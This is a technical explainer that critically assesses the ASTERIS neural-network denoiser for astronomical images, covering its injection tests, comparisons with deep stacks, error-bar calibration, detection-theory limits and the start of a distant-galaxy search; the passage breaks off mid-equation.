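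Stacking images with 6.3 times the total exposure would let astronomers detect stars one magnitude fainter and measure every faint star's flux 2.5 times more precisely. ASTERIS also reaches one magnitude fainter in this test, but its fluxes are only slightly more precise than those from the original eight exposures. So the network seems to be much better at detecting faint objects than at measuring their brightness. That may be enough for counting faint objects, but it is a poor substitute for more observing time when astronomers need colours, which they get by comparing fluxes in different filters.

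Guo and colleagues also compared the methods by the S/N inside the same circles. ASTERIS had the deepest 5σ limit, followed by Noise2Noise and then stacking. However, S/N in a denoised image has to be interpreted with care. If it is calculated as a star's flux divided by the scatter of the empty sky, denoising can raise it by flattening the sky, even if the error in the star's flux hardly changes. The team describes this S/N as a measure of visual performance and bases its main conclusions on completeness and purity.

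### One square of sky

The 2,000 backgrounds can't be statistically independent, though Guo describes them that way. They all show the same square of sky, and each uses eight of the same 168 exposures, which make only 21 sets of eight that don't overlap. On average, each exposure appears in 95 backgrounds, and about a third of all pairs of backgrounds share at least one exposure. The noise at a given pixel in two backgrounds has an average correlation of 1/21. By the formula for correlated exposures, averaging all 2,000 backgrounds would therefore reduce the noise no more than averaging 21 independent ones.

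This affects the precision of the results less than it might seem. The square has room for about 425 separate circles of the size used to measure a star. If the stars' positions vary from draw to draw, 21 independent sets of exposures provide roughly 9,000 separate samples of noise. That is far fewer than 50,000, but 1,000 independent stars are enough to measure a completeness of 90% to within about one percentage point.

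The larger problem is that one square can't show how the results vary across the sky. Guo and colleagues chose this one because it was empty, with no bright galaxies. Any leftover unevenness in its background appears at the same place in all 2,000 draws, so a single blotch could produce up to 2,000 false detections that a square without blotches would not. The purity figures therefore depend particularly on the choice of square.

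This could also work against ASTERIS. The square counts as empty because Source Extractor found nothing in it, but it could contain a real galaxy just below the detection limit. If so, ASTERIS might reveal the galaxy in repeated draws, and the test would count a false detection each time.

Guo and colleagues partly answer these objections with a second test in a larger and more crowded part of the GLIMPSE data. They masked the bright sources, injected artificial stars among the rest and again compared the completeness, purity and F-score of the different methods. GLIMPSE observed a massive cluster of galaxies, so its images have much more complicated backgrounds than the empty square. The team found similar improvements there, so the gain is unlikely to be peculiar to one quiet patch, although both tests used the same programme, filter and low detection threshold.

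### What the network had already seen

In *Science*, Guo states that the network in this test was trained on James Webb data from "four other observing programs". The word "other" appears to be a mistake, because the supplement lists GLIMPSE itself among the training data and the preprint names it as one of the four programmes. However, the empty square comes from A3, one of the three detectors whose F115W exposures Guo and colleagues held back from training.

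This separation is reasonable for a test with artificial stars, because the network was not trained on F115W noise from that detector. However, it was trained on F115W images from neighbouring detectors, with the same exposure time and dither pattern. The test therefore shows how ASTERIS performs on data very similar to its training data. A new programme with shorter exposures or a brighter background might be harder. Injecting stars into a programme that contributed nothing to the training would be a straightforward way to find out. The team had such a programme and used it for other tests.

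The artificial stars are also slightly idealized. Guo and colleagues added them after calibration, alignment and resampling, so each star has exactly the same shape and position in all eight exposures. A real star's image varies slightly between exposures because dithering places it on a different part of the pixel grid each time and small alignment errors remain after resampling. Since ASTERIS identifies signals that repeat between exposures, it may recover the artificial stars more easily than real ones of the same brightness. The artificial stars are also all points, while many faint galaxies are slightly extended. The later injection tests for the galaxy search use more realistic shapes.

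## Tests on real exposures, other exposure counts and another telescope

Nobody knows in advance which faint galaxies a real image contains, so the best check on ASTERIS outside the injection tests is a much deeper image of the same field. GLIMPSE provides one, with 168 exposures in some filters. Guo cleaned eight of them with the network from the injection tests and compared the result with a stack of all 168.

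### Eight exposures against 168

The main comparison uses a crowded patch of sky near a bright source, seen through the F115W filter. The noise in the deep stack should be √21 (about 4.6) times lower than in a stack of eight exposures. A source with an S/N of 5 in the deep stack would therefore have an S/N of about 1.1 in the stack of eight.

Source Extractor found 169 sources in the deep stack. With the same settings, it recovered 97 of them from the ASTERIS image and 50 from the ordinary stack of eight exposures. (The preprint gives 168 and 93 instead of 169 and 97.) ASTERIS nearly doubled the number of real sources recovered but still missed 72.

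These counts agree fairly well with the injection tests. Going from eight exposures to 168 should reach 1.65 magnitudes fainter, and it multiplied the number of sources by 3.4. If the number of sources grows by the same factor with every magnitude, the increase from 50 to 97 corresponds to a gain in magnitudes of

$$1.65\times\frac{\log(97/50)}{\log(169/50)} \approx 0.9$$

With artificial stars, the gain was about 1.0 magnitude at 90% completeness. The estimate of 0.9 is rough because it comes from one small field, where light from the bright source may keep the deep stack from reaching its full depth.

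The counts don't measure false detections. Guo reports checking that the matched sources are real, but doesn't say how many detections in the ASTERIS image had no match in the deep stack. That number would have been useful, because the deep stack should show almost any real source that ASTERIS can find in eight exposures.

Guo also reports that the matched sources kept their brightness. The supporting plot compares fluxes in the ASTERIS image with those in the ordinary stack of the same eight exposures. Both contain the same noise, so their agreement shows that the network changed the fluxes little, but not that the fluxes are correct. The plot is also of little use for checking sources that only ASTERIS revealed, because the ordinary stack barely shows them. A comparison with the deep stack would have been a stricter test.

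The images also overlap slightly. GLIMPSE took only 168 exposures in this filter, so the deep stack includes the eight that ASTERIS cleaned. In *FiDeR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem when they tested their own denoiser on nine NIRCam exposures by comparing each cleaned exposure with the mean of the other eight. For a second test, they had only three exposures and used all three as the reference. They note that the tested exposure's noise then correlates with the measured error.

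The overlap matters less when the deep stack has 168 exposures. A noise bump in the stack of eight adds only 1/21 of its height to the deep stack, so a 5σ bump would appear there at about 1.1σ. That is rarely enough to make a false source look real unless the detection threshold is very low. Leaving the eight exposures out of the deep stack would remove the overlap and reduce its depth by only 0.03 magnitudes.

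### ASTERIS on all 168 exposures

The network takes eight images at a time, so the team averaged the full set of exposures in groups of 21. Guo then applied ASTERIS and found 229 sources, 35% more than in the ordinary deep stack.

The deep stack can't confirm the additional sources, since both images come from the same 168 exposures. It was a good check on the eight-exposure result because it contained 160 exposures that the network hadn't received. A source that appears only in the ASTERIS image could be a real galaxy just below the stack's limit or leftover noise. At least 60 of the 229 sources appear only there, and more do if ASTERIS missed some of the original 169. An ordinary stack one magnitude deeper would need about 1,060 exposures, or more than ten days of observation.

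Guo concludes that ASTERIS can find additional sources in existing data. The eight-exposure test makes this plausible, but averages of 21 exposures have different noise from the single exposures in that test, because averaging doesn't reduce patterns that all the exposures share. If the noise in any two exposures has a correlation $\rho$ of 1%, the noise in two such averages has a correlation of

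$$\frac{21\rho}{1+20\rho} = \frac{0.21}{1.20} = 17.5\%$$

Uneven background would therefore make up a much larger share of the noise in the network's input and, like a real source, would appear in all eight images. Images through other filters could help show which of the additional sources are real, since a real galaxy usually appears at neighbouring wavelengths too.

### Spiral arms and a lensed arc

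Source counts don't show whether ASTERIS preserves the shapes of faint, extended objects. For this, Guo used structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares an image with a reference one small window at a time. For a window $x$ in the image and the same window $y$ in the reference,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

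Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the two windows. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by values close to zero. The software moves the window across the image and averages the scores. Identical images score 1. Wang and colleagues use windows of 11 by 11 pixels and give the central pixels more weight.

Guo reports scores for the arms of a spiral galaxy and for a gravitationally lensed arc, the image of a distant galaxy stretched by the gravity of matter in front of it. In both cases, the reference is the stack of 168 exposures.

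| Object | Filter | SSIM, stack of eight | SSIM, ASTERIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral arms | F090W | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Lensed arc | F115W | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Noise lowers the score because it increases the variance of the image without increasing its covariance with the reference. If the average brightness is right, the reference has negligible noise and the constants in SSIM are small, SSIM is about $2/(2+n)$, where $n$ is the variance of the noise in the image divided by the variance of the real structure. A score of 0.37 gives $n = 3.4$, and 0.67 gives $n = 1.0$. By this estimate, ASTERIS reduced the noise variance around the spiral arms by a factor of about 3.5, as much as a stack of 28 exposures would. For the arc, the factor is 3.0 and the equivalent stack has 24 exposures. Matching ASTERIS at finding artificial stars would take a much larger stack, of about 50 exposures.

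However, a denoiser can dim an object and still get a good score. A noise-free image with the right average brightness but only half the true contrast would score 0.8, so the arc could have the wrong contrast despite its SSIM of 0.81. Guo and colleagues also plot the brightness along a line through each object in the ASTERIS image, the ordinary stack and the deep stack. These plots can reveal dimming, but only along that line.

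SSIM scores from different images aren't comparable either. In their NIRCam test, Wang and colleagues reduced the typical error around a star from 13.4 to 7.4 counts, but SSIM rose only from 0.9997 to 0.9998 because the star was much brighter than the noise. In one of their simulations, BM3D got a higher SSIM than their own method (0.959 against 0.941), even though its typical error was 2.6 times as large. The large improvements Guo reports partly reflect how faint the chosen objects were.

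Guo reports a similar improvement for a group of faint, diffuse galaxies in the F444W filter, without a score.

### A programme left out of training

All these tests use GLIMPSE, so the network had probably seen many of the same galaxies during training. Guo and colleagues therefore also applied ASTERIS to "Medium Bands, Mega Science", a James Webb survey of the galaxy cluster Abell 2744 that contributed no training data.

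Mega Science covers a different field from the training data, and its exposures are shorter, lasting about 510 seconds rather than at least 730. Five of its 13 filters don't appear in the training data. The team left it out of training because most of its filters have only eight exposures, and training takes 16.

There are also too few exposures to make a deep reference image. Guo and colleagues show colour and greyscale pictures in which more faint sources stand out after denoising, and conclude that the trained network works across NIRCam programmes with different exposure times. They give no counts of real or false sources for this survey. Chen and colleagues, who denoised images from a different galaxy survey, treat such before-and-after pictures as illustrations and base their assessment on measured fluxes.

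The F090W filter has 16 exposures, so one could test ASTERIS by cleaning two separate sets of eight and counting how many sources appear in both. Random noise would rarely produce a false source at the same position twice. A test with artificial stars would also work in any of the filters.

### Fewer than eight exposures, or more

Many wide-area surveys take only a few exposures of each spot. For these, Guo trained a second version of ASTERIS that uses four exposures. Its gain at 90% completeness is 0.7 magnitudes, compared with 1.0 for the eight-exposure version. Guo attributes the difference to four exposures containing less information than eight.

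If the 0.7-magnitude gain is relative to an ordinary stack of four exposures, the four-exposure version matches the depth of a stack of about 15, and the eight-exposure version matches that of about 50. Four exposures with ASTERIS would reach about 0.3 magnitudes fainter than an ordinary stack of eight. But going from four exposures to eight would add nearly 0.7 magnitudes with ASTERIS, compared with 0.38 with stacking, so an observer planning to use ASTERIS has a good reason to take all eight.

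When there are more than eight exposures, astronomers can average them in groups first, as the team did with the 168. For example, 24 exposures make eight groups of three. The groups don't have to be exactly equal, so 21 exposures could form five groups of three and three groups of two. Guo tested 21 exposures with the eight-exposure version and seven with the four-exposure version. Guo and colleagues recommend keeping the groups similar in depth so that the inputs don't vary much in quality.

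Grouping exposures gave worse results in one test on a crowded field, however. Guo and colleagues averaged eight exposures into four pairs and cleaned them with the four-exposure version, which found fewer of the real sources than the eight-exposure version did when given all eight separately. This suggests that averaging destroys information the network can use, such as whether a bright pixel appears in one exposure or in both. But the two versions were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

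Grouping also changes which pixels the network cleans. ASTERIS sets aside values above 3σ, and σ is 4.6 times smaller in an average of 21 exposures than in a single exposure. This makes the cutoff 1.65 magnitudes fainter, so fainter pixels bypass the network.

The order of the exposures makes almost no difference in the injection test, which Guo and colleagues repeated with five different orders, or in real F090W images.

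### Why duplicated exposures produce false sources

Guo strongly advises against entering each of four exposures twice in order to use the eight-exposure version, because this increases the number of false sources. In tests on a crowded F115W field, Guo and colleagues filled the eight places with copies of one, two or four exposures. Many false sources appeared even when four exposures were each entered twice. Eight different exposures gave a much cleaner result.

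This is because ASTERIS relies on the noise being independent between exposures. During training, only real sources and any shared residue appeared at the same place in every exposure. In eight copies of one exposure, every noise bump also appears at the same place each time.

If the input contains $m$ different exposures, each repeated $8/m$ times, the noise in their average is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, but the network was trained on inputs whose average has noise of only $\sigma/\sqrt{8}$. A bump that would be a 5σ source in eight independent exposures is then a fluctuation of only $5\sqrt{m/8}$ standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the number of pixels that would exceed this level by chance in an empty field of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels, if the noise in each pixel were independent and followed a bell curve.

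| Different exposures | Copies of each | Real significance of an apparent 5σ bump | Pixels above this level by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.8σ | about 105,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5σ | about 17,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.5σ | about 550 |
| 8 | 1 | 5σ | about 1 |

These figures show why duplicating each exposure even once does so much damage. They aren't predictions of how many false sources the network would produce, because it also uses neighbouring pixels. A detector flaw that appears at the same spot on the sky in several exposures would have a similar but smaller effect.

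### Moving to the Subaru telescope

To test whether ASTERIS works with other instruments, the team used 2.15 μm images from MOIRCS, a near-infrared camera on the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope in Hawaii. At that wavelength, the sky is much brighter from the ground than from space. Air turbulence also blurred the stars to about 0.7 arcseconds, nearly 20 times the width that Guo and colleagues give for James Webb's PSF in F115W.

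Guo and colleagues first applied the network trained on James Webb data to eight Subaru exposures of three seconds each. It produced several false sources, which they blame mainly on the atmosphere. Atmospheric blurring could matter because a star in these Subaru images covers several pixels, while a star in a James Webb image can be about one pixel wide. A sharp one-pixel bump in the Subaru data therefore can't be a star, but a network trained on James Webb images would not have learned to reject it. Turbulence also changes from moment to moment, so a real star looks slightly different from one exposure to the next.

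The team then trained a new network on Subaru images from 2017 and 2024, taken through three filters, and tested it on images from 2025. This separates training and test data more cleanly than the GLIMPSE tests did, where both came from the same programme. The team compared the result with a stack totalling 2,088 seconds, 87 times the exposure of the eight test images. By the square-root law, that stack should reach 2.4 magnitudes deeper, so it is a better reference here than the 168 exposures were in the earlier test.

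According to Guo and colleagues, the new network recovered the faint sources with few false detections. They show this for only one group of sources and don't report completeness or purity. The Subaru test is therefore evidence that the method can work from the ground, but it doesn't show how much depth the method gains there.

They recommend training a new network for each instrument. The James Webb results suggest that a new field, exposure time or filter doesn't require retraining if the camera and detector type stay the same. The Subaru test changed the telescope, camera and atmosphere at once, so it can't show which change caused the false sources. A network trained on NIRCam might do better on another space camera with similarly sharp images, but that would need to be tested.

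Tsinghua University describes the Subaru result as "cross-platform compatibility" and presents ASTERIS as a future universal platform for projects such as the MUltiplexed Survey Telescope (MUST). The same design and training method worked on both telescopes, but each telescope had its own trained network. Applying ASTERIS to MUST would be a larger step, because ASTERIS cleans images and MUST's planners intend it mainly for recording spectra.

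### Later use

In June 2026, some of the same researchers used ASTERIS to find a faint candidate lensed galaxy, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10*. They put its redshift at about 10, which means cosmic expansion has stretched its light elevenfold. It lies behind Abell S1063, the cluster that GLIMPSE observed, and they estimate that the cluster magnifies it about 43 times. All but one of the paper's authors work at Tsinghua.

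Yu and colleagues searched a combination of three denoised long-wavelength images and selected the candidate by its colours. Its colours measured in the original images fell outside the selection limits, and they present this as evidence of what ASTERIS adds.

For the detailed measurements, however, they used the images without denoising. They had to model and subtract a bright galaxy in front of the candidate, and they write that this works better when the images keep their original noise. They also measured the fluxes for the redshift estimate in these images. The candidate was clearly visible in F150W and below 2σ in F115W, as expected for a galaxy at that distance. No spectrum has confirmed the redshift estimate.

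This makes it harder to tell how much ASTERIS contributed. The original images gave the wrong colours in the initial search, but gave suitable ones after the team subtracted the foreground galaxy. Subtracting that galaxy first might have been enough to find the candidate without denoising. The field isn't a new test of the network either, because the original training data included GLIMPSE images in all three filters used for the search.

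It is common practice to find objects in denoised images and measure them in the original ones. Vaheb and colleagues, who developed a different denoiser, note that astronomers usually prefer raw frames for subtle analysis, even when denoising loses very little signal. This approach also suits ASTERIS, which improved detection much more than flux measurements in the injection tests.

No group outside Tsinghua appears to have published results from ASTERIS by early December 2026. In November, Wang and colleagues compared their method with six other denoisers, partly on James Webb images, but didn't include ASTERIS. Their method cleans one exposure at a time by partly reversing the telescope's blur and then restoring the blur. Testing both methods on the same eight exposures would also help show how much ASTERIS gains from processing them together.

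## What a detection means in a denoised image

Astronomers quote the significance of a faint source as a number of σ. In a plain stack, they can use that number to judge both how rarely noise alone would produce such a bump and how precisely they know the source's brightness. After denoising, one value of σ may no longer be right for either purpose.

### Why 5σ can change its meaning

In a plain stack, a faint source adds light but hardly any noise. In the earlier Hubble example, the source's 9,000 electrons raise the noise from 1,000 electrons to only about 1,004. An astronomer can therefore measure the scatter in empty sky and use it as the error at the source. Averaging also makes the noise approximately follow a bell curve, which has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of exceeding 5σ.

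ASTERIS is nonlinear, so its output for a source plus noise differs from the sum of its outputs for each alone. The network pulls values towards a flat background where the exposures show no sign of a source. Where the evidence is ambiguous, a small change in the noise can determine whether a faint peak survives. The output can therefore vary much more at a faint source than in empty sky.

In the earlier single-pixel example, where 1% of pixels contain a source of flux 3σ, the ideal output scatters by only 0.10σ on empty pixels but by 1.1σ at real sources, which is slightly more than before denoising. An error bar taken from empty sky would therefore be 11 times too small for a real source.

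| Original reading | Apparent S/N after denoising | Empty pixels that reach it | Probability of a real source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1.3 | 1 in 44 | 4% |
| 2.5σ | 5 | 1 in 160 | 17% |
| 3σ | 14 | 1 in 740 | 48% |
| 4σ | 28 | 1 in 32,000 | 95% |

Denoising turns a 2.5σ reading into an apparent 5σ detection, but the reading is still probably noise. The apparent signal-to-noise ratio is the denoised output divided by the scatter of the denoised empty sky, and the false-alarm rates of a normal distribution don't apply to it.

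ASTERIS uses many pixels and eight exposures, so these factors aren't estimates of its errors. But the same problem could affect it, and Guo takes the flux errors of the distant-galaxy candidates from source-free sky. The injection tests give some reason for concern, because ASTERIS clearly flattened the background but measured the fluxes of faint stars only slightly more precisely than the stack did.

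### How to check the error bars

The direct test is to inject many sources of known flux $f_{\text{true}}$, denoise the exposures, and measure each source at its known position. For each one, an astronomer then calculates

$$z = \frac{f_{\text{measured}} - f_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{quoted}}}$$

If the quoted errors are right, the values of $z$ have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A standard deviation of 2 would mean that the true errors are twice the quoted ones, so a flux quoted at 5σ would really be 2.5σ. The test has to be run separately for each magnitude bin, because bright sources could hide a problem with faint ones. A thousand independent sources per bin would be enough to measure the standard deviation to about 2%.

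The artificial sources must be added to the separate exposures before denoising. If they were added to the finished image, they would be on sky that the network had already flattened, and the test would not measure how the network affects sources.

Guo and colleagues already have the measurements for this test from their 50,000 artificial stars, but they don't report comparing the spread in those measurements with the errors estimated from empty sky.

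GLIMPSE's 168 exposures can be split into 21 separate sets of eight, so one could also check the network on a real source by denoising each set and measuring the same faint galaxy 21 times. The scatter of those measurements would give the random error at the galaxy itself to within about 16%. It wouldn't reveal whether the network dims the galaxy by the same amount every time, so the injected sources are still necessary.

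Denoised images need a separate calibration of the false-alarm rate. With ordinary stacks, astronomers can estimate this rate by inverting the image and searching the negative, where any "source" must be noise. This works poorly after denoising because the network has learned that sources are positive. It may flatten dips more than bumps, which would leave too few false sources in the negative. Comparing detections with a much deeper image is safer.

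Training the network several times doesn't give the right error either. In *Weak-signal extraction enabled by deep-neural-network denoising of diffraction data*, Oppliger, Denner and colleagues (2022) trained a denoiser for X-ray images five times from different starting points and used the standard deviation of the five results as error bars. All five networks receive the same noisy image, so if a noise bump shifts all five results in the same way, the error bar can be small even though the result is wrong.

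### The limit from detection theory

However clever a denoiser is, there is a limit to how well anyone can detect a source in given data. Suppose an astronomer has to choose between two hypotheses about one position: that the exposures $x$ contain only noise, with probability density $p_0(x)$, or that they also contain a particular source, with density $p_1(x)$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

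Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that reporting a source whenever $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold $k$ detects at least as many sources as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

The proof is short. Let $\varphi^*(x)$ be 1 where the likelihood-ratio test reports a source and 0 elsewhere, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the probability that some rival test reports one. Wherever $p_1 > k\,p_0$, $\varphi^*$ is 1 and can't be smaller than $\varphi$. Wherever $p_1 < k\,p_0$, it is 0 and can't be larger. The product $(\varphi^*-\varphi)(p_1 - k\,p_0)$ is therefore never negative. Adding it up over all possible data gives

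$$D^* - D \ge k\,(A^* - A)$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $A$ the false-alarm rate. If the two false-alarm rates are equal, the right side is zero and $D^*$ is at least as large as $D$.

This limit applies to ASTERIS too. The network calculates its image from the exposures, so searching that image is just another test on the same exposures. Denoising can lose information but can't create it. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising* (2021) examines such losses in medical imaging. It uses an "ideal observer", a detector that makes the best possible use of the data, and several simpler detectors to compare detection before and after denoising. In the cases it covers, a denoising network could remove information that mattered for detection.

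The lemma doesn't rule out the improvement that Guo and colleagues report, because the likelihood-ratio test requires exact formulas for $p_0$ and $p_1$, and nobody has them for real telescope noise. Astronomers instead search a stack with Source Extractor, which may fall well short of the lemma's limit. A network can detect some of the signals that this simpler search misses.

Rescaling each pixel independently can't help, though. In the table above, a higher reading always gives a higher output, so the candidates keep their order. A threshold of 5σ in the denoised image selects the same pixels as a threshold of 2.5σ in the original, with the same completeness and purity. If sources are equally likely everywhere, knowing how common they are doesn't change the order either, because it multiplies every likelihood ratio by the same number.

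### Where one magnitude could come from

A gain of one magnitude at the same completeness and purity amounts to a 2.5-fold improvement in S/N. It requires information that the ordinary search does not use, and the network could get that information from a few places.

One source of the gain is the neighbouring pixels. The circle that Guo and colleagues use to measure stars contains 83% of a star's light but also the noise of about 38 pixels. If the noise is white, a star of flux $f$ has an S/N in the circle of $0.83f/(\sigma\sqrt{38})$, or about $0.13f/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise per pixel. If the central pixel receives a quarter of the light, a matched filter reaches at least $0.25f/\sigma$, which is 0.7 magnitudes better. This could account for much of the gain in measured S/N, but it probably explains less of the gain in completeness, as the small improvement from Noise2Noise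 suggests.

The network could also recognise part of the noise, such as a stripe, a blotch or a weak cosmic-ray hit, and remove it. If it removes a fraction $q$ of the noise variance without affecting the source, the gain in magnitudes is

$$\Delta m = -1.25\,\log_{10}(1-q)$$

Gaining half a magnitude of depth requires removing 60% of the noise variance, and gaining a full magnitude requires removing 84%. Those are large fractions for images from which Guo and colleagues had already subtracted the 1/f stripes. No network can predict photon noise from the surrounding pixels, so measuring how much of the variance in NIRCam exposures is photon noise would set an upper limit on this contribution.

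Learning what sources look like mostly helps a network reject things that aren't sources. It can learn, for example, that a blotch is too wide to be a star or that a spike is too narrow. This should improve purity more than completeness, and ASTERIS did gain more in purity, though the low detection threshold in that test may also explain the difference.

Guo and colleagues don't break the gain down in this way. A useful control would be to train and test ASTERIS on simulated exposures with purely white, Gaussian noise. No method can beat a matched filter with such noise, so the network's lead over a properly filtered stack should disappear. If the lead remained, the comparison would be biased in the network's favor.

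### What happens to unusual objects

Training biases a denoiser against objects that were rare in the training data. Suppose a faint smudge could be either a point source or a thin arc, and the training images contained 100 point sources for every such arc. Even if the observed exposures would be 10 times more probable with an arc than with a point source, the odds are still 10 to 1 in favour of a point source. The expected signal is then a blend of 91% point source and 9% arc.

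This effect weakens quickly for brighter objects. With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows with the square of the S/N, so doubling the S/N raises a ratio of 10 to 10,000. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the arc, and the network would reproduce it almost correctly. The risk is therefore greatest for unusual shapes near the detection limit, where ASTERIS is also most useful.

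ASTERIS has learned to treat anything that doesn't repeat from one exposure to the next as noise. An asteroid appears at a different place in each exposure, and a brief flash appears in only one, so astronomers looking for objects that move or flare should search the original exposures.

Some evidence suggests that a denoiser can recover signals that were absent from its training data. Oppliger and colleagues looked for charge-density waves, regular ripples in a crystal's electrons that leave faint rods in X-ray images. They removed every image with an obvious rod from the training data, and the network still brought out the rods in the test images. It had evidently learned enough about the noise to preserve a signal it wasn't trained on. But they trained it on pairs of 1-second and 20-second exposures, so the targets were much cleaner than those for ASTERIS.

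### Invented and lost sources

Guo warns that earlier self-supervised denoisers can introduce artefacts and miss real sources even when the image looks clean, and cites *Weak signal extraction enabled by deep neural network denoising of diffraction data* (Oppliger, Denner and colleagues, 2024). The citation is slightly odd because the main conclusion of its 2022 preprint is that denoising can be quantitatively accurate if the network trains on measured noise. The preprint also notes that everyday denoising may add false details.

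Some results in Oppliger and colleagues' preprint show how a clean image can mislead. When they trained one of their networks on simulated noise and applied it to real images, the rods stood out from the background about as well as in exposures 20 times as long. But along one crystal axis, the average error in the rods' position was 0.42 units, compared with 0.25 in the untreated images. Training on real noise reduced the error to 0.15. In another comparison, a network trained only to minimize absolute error produced an even background but didn't reproduce the faint signal faithfully.

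ASTERIS trains on real noise, so it avoids the first of these problems as long as the new images resemble the training data. Outside those conditions, it has produced false sources, as when Guo and colleagues gave it duplicated exposures or applied the network trained on James Webb images to Subaru images.

Hogg and Villar (2024) raise a subtler objection in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, which predates ASTERIS and doesn't discuss it. They argue that a trained network's estimate depends on its whole training set as well as on the new data. This can make each estimate more accurate on average but slightly biased, which becomes a problem when scientists combine many estimates. If a network dims each of 100 galaxies by 10%, and each flux also has a random error of 50%, averaging reduces the random error to 5% but leaves the 10% bias. Hogg and Villar show that this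 can happen even if the new data closely resemble the training data.

They see no general fix, because there is rarely enough validation data to measure the bias. Astronomers who use ASTERIS can inject as many artificial sources as they like to measure it, but the correction would only be as good as the assumed shapes and brightnesses of those sources.

Hogg and Villar also describe uses of machine learning that they consider safe, and ASTERIS fits some of them. One is modelling backgrounds and instrument effects, which scientists need to remove but don't need to understand in detail. Another is proposing objects for follow-up, because an independent observation can confirm a discovery however it was found. By this reasoning, a denoised image is good for finding candidates, but using it to measure a population of them is riskier. ASTERIS models noise, but its output is an estimate of the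 sky, so whatever it has learned about typical galaxies goes into the measurements.

Guo answers the worry about artefacts with the benchmark results. ASTERIS had higher purity than stacking and showed no systematic error in the brightness of the artificial stars, and 97 faint sources had matches in the 168-exposure image. This is good evidence that ASTERIS doesn't fill ordinary NIRCam images with invented sources. It is weaker evidence about odd shapes, because the artificial stars were all points, and it doesn't establish how large the error bars should be.

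The evidence on lost sources is also incomplete, because Guo doesn't say whether those 97 sources include all 50 that the ordinary stack recovered. If a few sources appeared only in the stack, astronomers would have a reason to search both images.

### Outside reactions

Sky & Telescope's *AI Reveals New Galaxies in James Webb Space Telescope Images* (3 March 2026) reports features "a full magnitude fainter than before". By early December 2026, no comments from outside astronomers on whether the new detections are real had turned up, nor had a technical comment on the paper or an independent rerun of its tests. Vaheb and colleagues criticised ASTERIS, but for the number of exposures and the amount of computation it needs. Since the code, trained networks and telescope data are public, another group could check the error bars without new observations.

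## The search for very distant galaxies

Guo and colleagues used ASTERIS to look for galaxies from the universe's first 540 million years or so. They searched the JADES Origins Field, a patch of sky that the James Webb Space Telescope observed in unusual depth for one of its main surveys. The field covers 9.08 square arcminutes, about one-eightieth of the area of the full Moon. Very few of the objects they found have a spectrum, so they estimated the distances from each object's brightness through different filters.

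### The Lyman break and its imitators

In the early universe, neutral hydrogen filled the space between galaxies. It absorbed nearly all the light that a galaxy emitted at wavelengths shorter than 0.1216 μm, in the ultraviolet, so the galaxy's spectrum drops abruptly there. Astronomers call this drop the Lyman break. Cosmic expansion stretches the light by a factor of $1+z$, where $z$ is the redshift, and the break reaches the telescope at

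$$\lambda = 0.1216\ \mu\text{m}\times(1+z)$$

At redshift 10, the Lyman-alpha break falls at 1.34 μm, so the galaxy is visible through F150W and longer-wavelength filters but not through F115W or F090W. Astronomers call it an F115W dropout. Galaxies at redshifts of about 12 to 16 also drop out of F150W, and those at about 16 to 22.5 drop out of F200W as well.

Nearer galaxies can have a similar drop at about 0.4 μm, because hydrogen in the atmospheres of their stars absorbs light at shorter wavelengths. This is the Balmer break. It lands at the same observed wavelength as a distant galaxy's Lyman break if

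$$1+z_{\text{far}} = \frac{0.4}{0.1216}\,(1+z_{\text{near}}) \approx 3.3\,(1+z_{\text{near}})$$

A galaxy at redshift 2 can therefore be mistaken for one at about 9, and a galaxy at 2.5 for one at about 10.5. Some light remains on the short-wavelength side of a Balmer break, whereas almost none remains on that side of a Lyman break. A deep enough image shows this remaining light, which identifies the galaxy as the nearer one. If the source is barely brighter than the noise, the two breaks look the same.

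Dust can also imitate the Lyman break, because it dims blue light more than red. Strong emission lines can do the same by making a galaxy brighter in the redder filters. *Pushing JWST to the extremes* (Castellano, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) describes CEERS-93316, which looked like a strong candidate at redshift 16 until a spectrum showed that its redshift was 4.9. Its red colour and extremely bright emission lines had combined to mimic the colours of a Lyman break.

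### How the team selected candidates

NIRCam imaged the field through 14 filters, seven wide-band and seven medium-band. After cleaning the images with ASTERIS, Guo and colleagues added the F277W, F356W and F444W images together and ran Source Extractor on the sum with a threshold of 1.3σ. They then measured each source's brightness in every filter within a circle of radius 0.1 arcseconds and corrected for the light that falls outside it.

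To count as an F115W dropout, a source had to pass five tests:

- It is at least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in F115W than in F150W, a factor of 3.3 in flux.
- Its S/N exceeds 2 in every wide filter redder than F115W, and exceeds 5 in more than half of the redder filters, counting the medium-width F410M.
- It doesn't appear in F090W, the only wide filter bluer than F115W.
- It is less than 1.0 magnitude fainter in F150W than in F277W, which excludes very red objects.
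- The drop between F115W and F150W exceeds the difference between F150W and F277W by at least 1.3 magnitudes, so that a steadily reddening spectrum doesn't count as a break.

The tests for F150W and F200W dropouts follow the same pattern, one or two filters further to the red.

Next, a program called EAZY estimated each source's redshift by comparing its fluxes with model galaxy spectra, called templates, at every redshift from 0.01 to 22.5. For each redshift, such a program finds the template with the lowest

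$$\chi^2(z) = \sum_k\left(\frac{f_k - A\,t_k(z)}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

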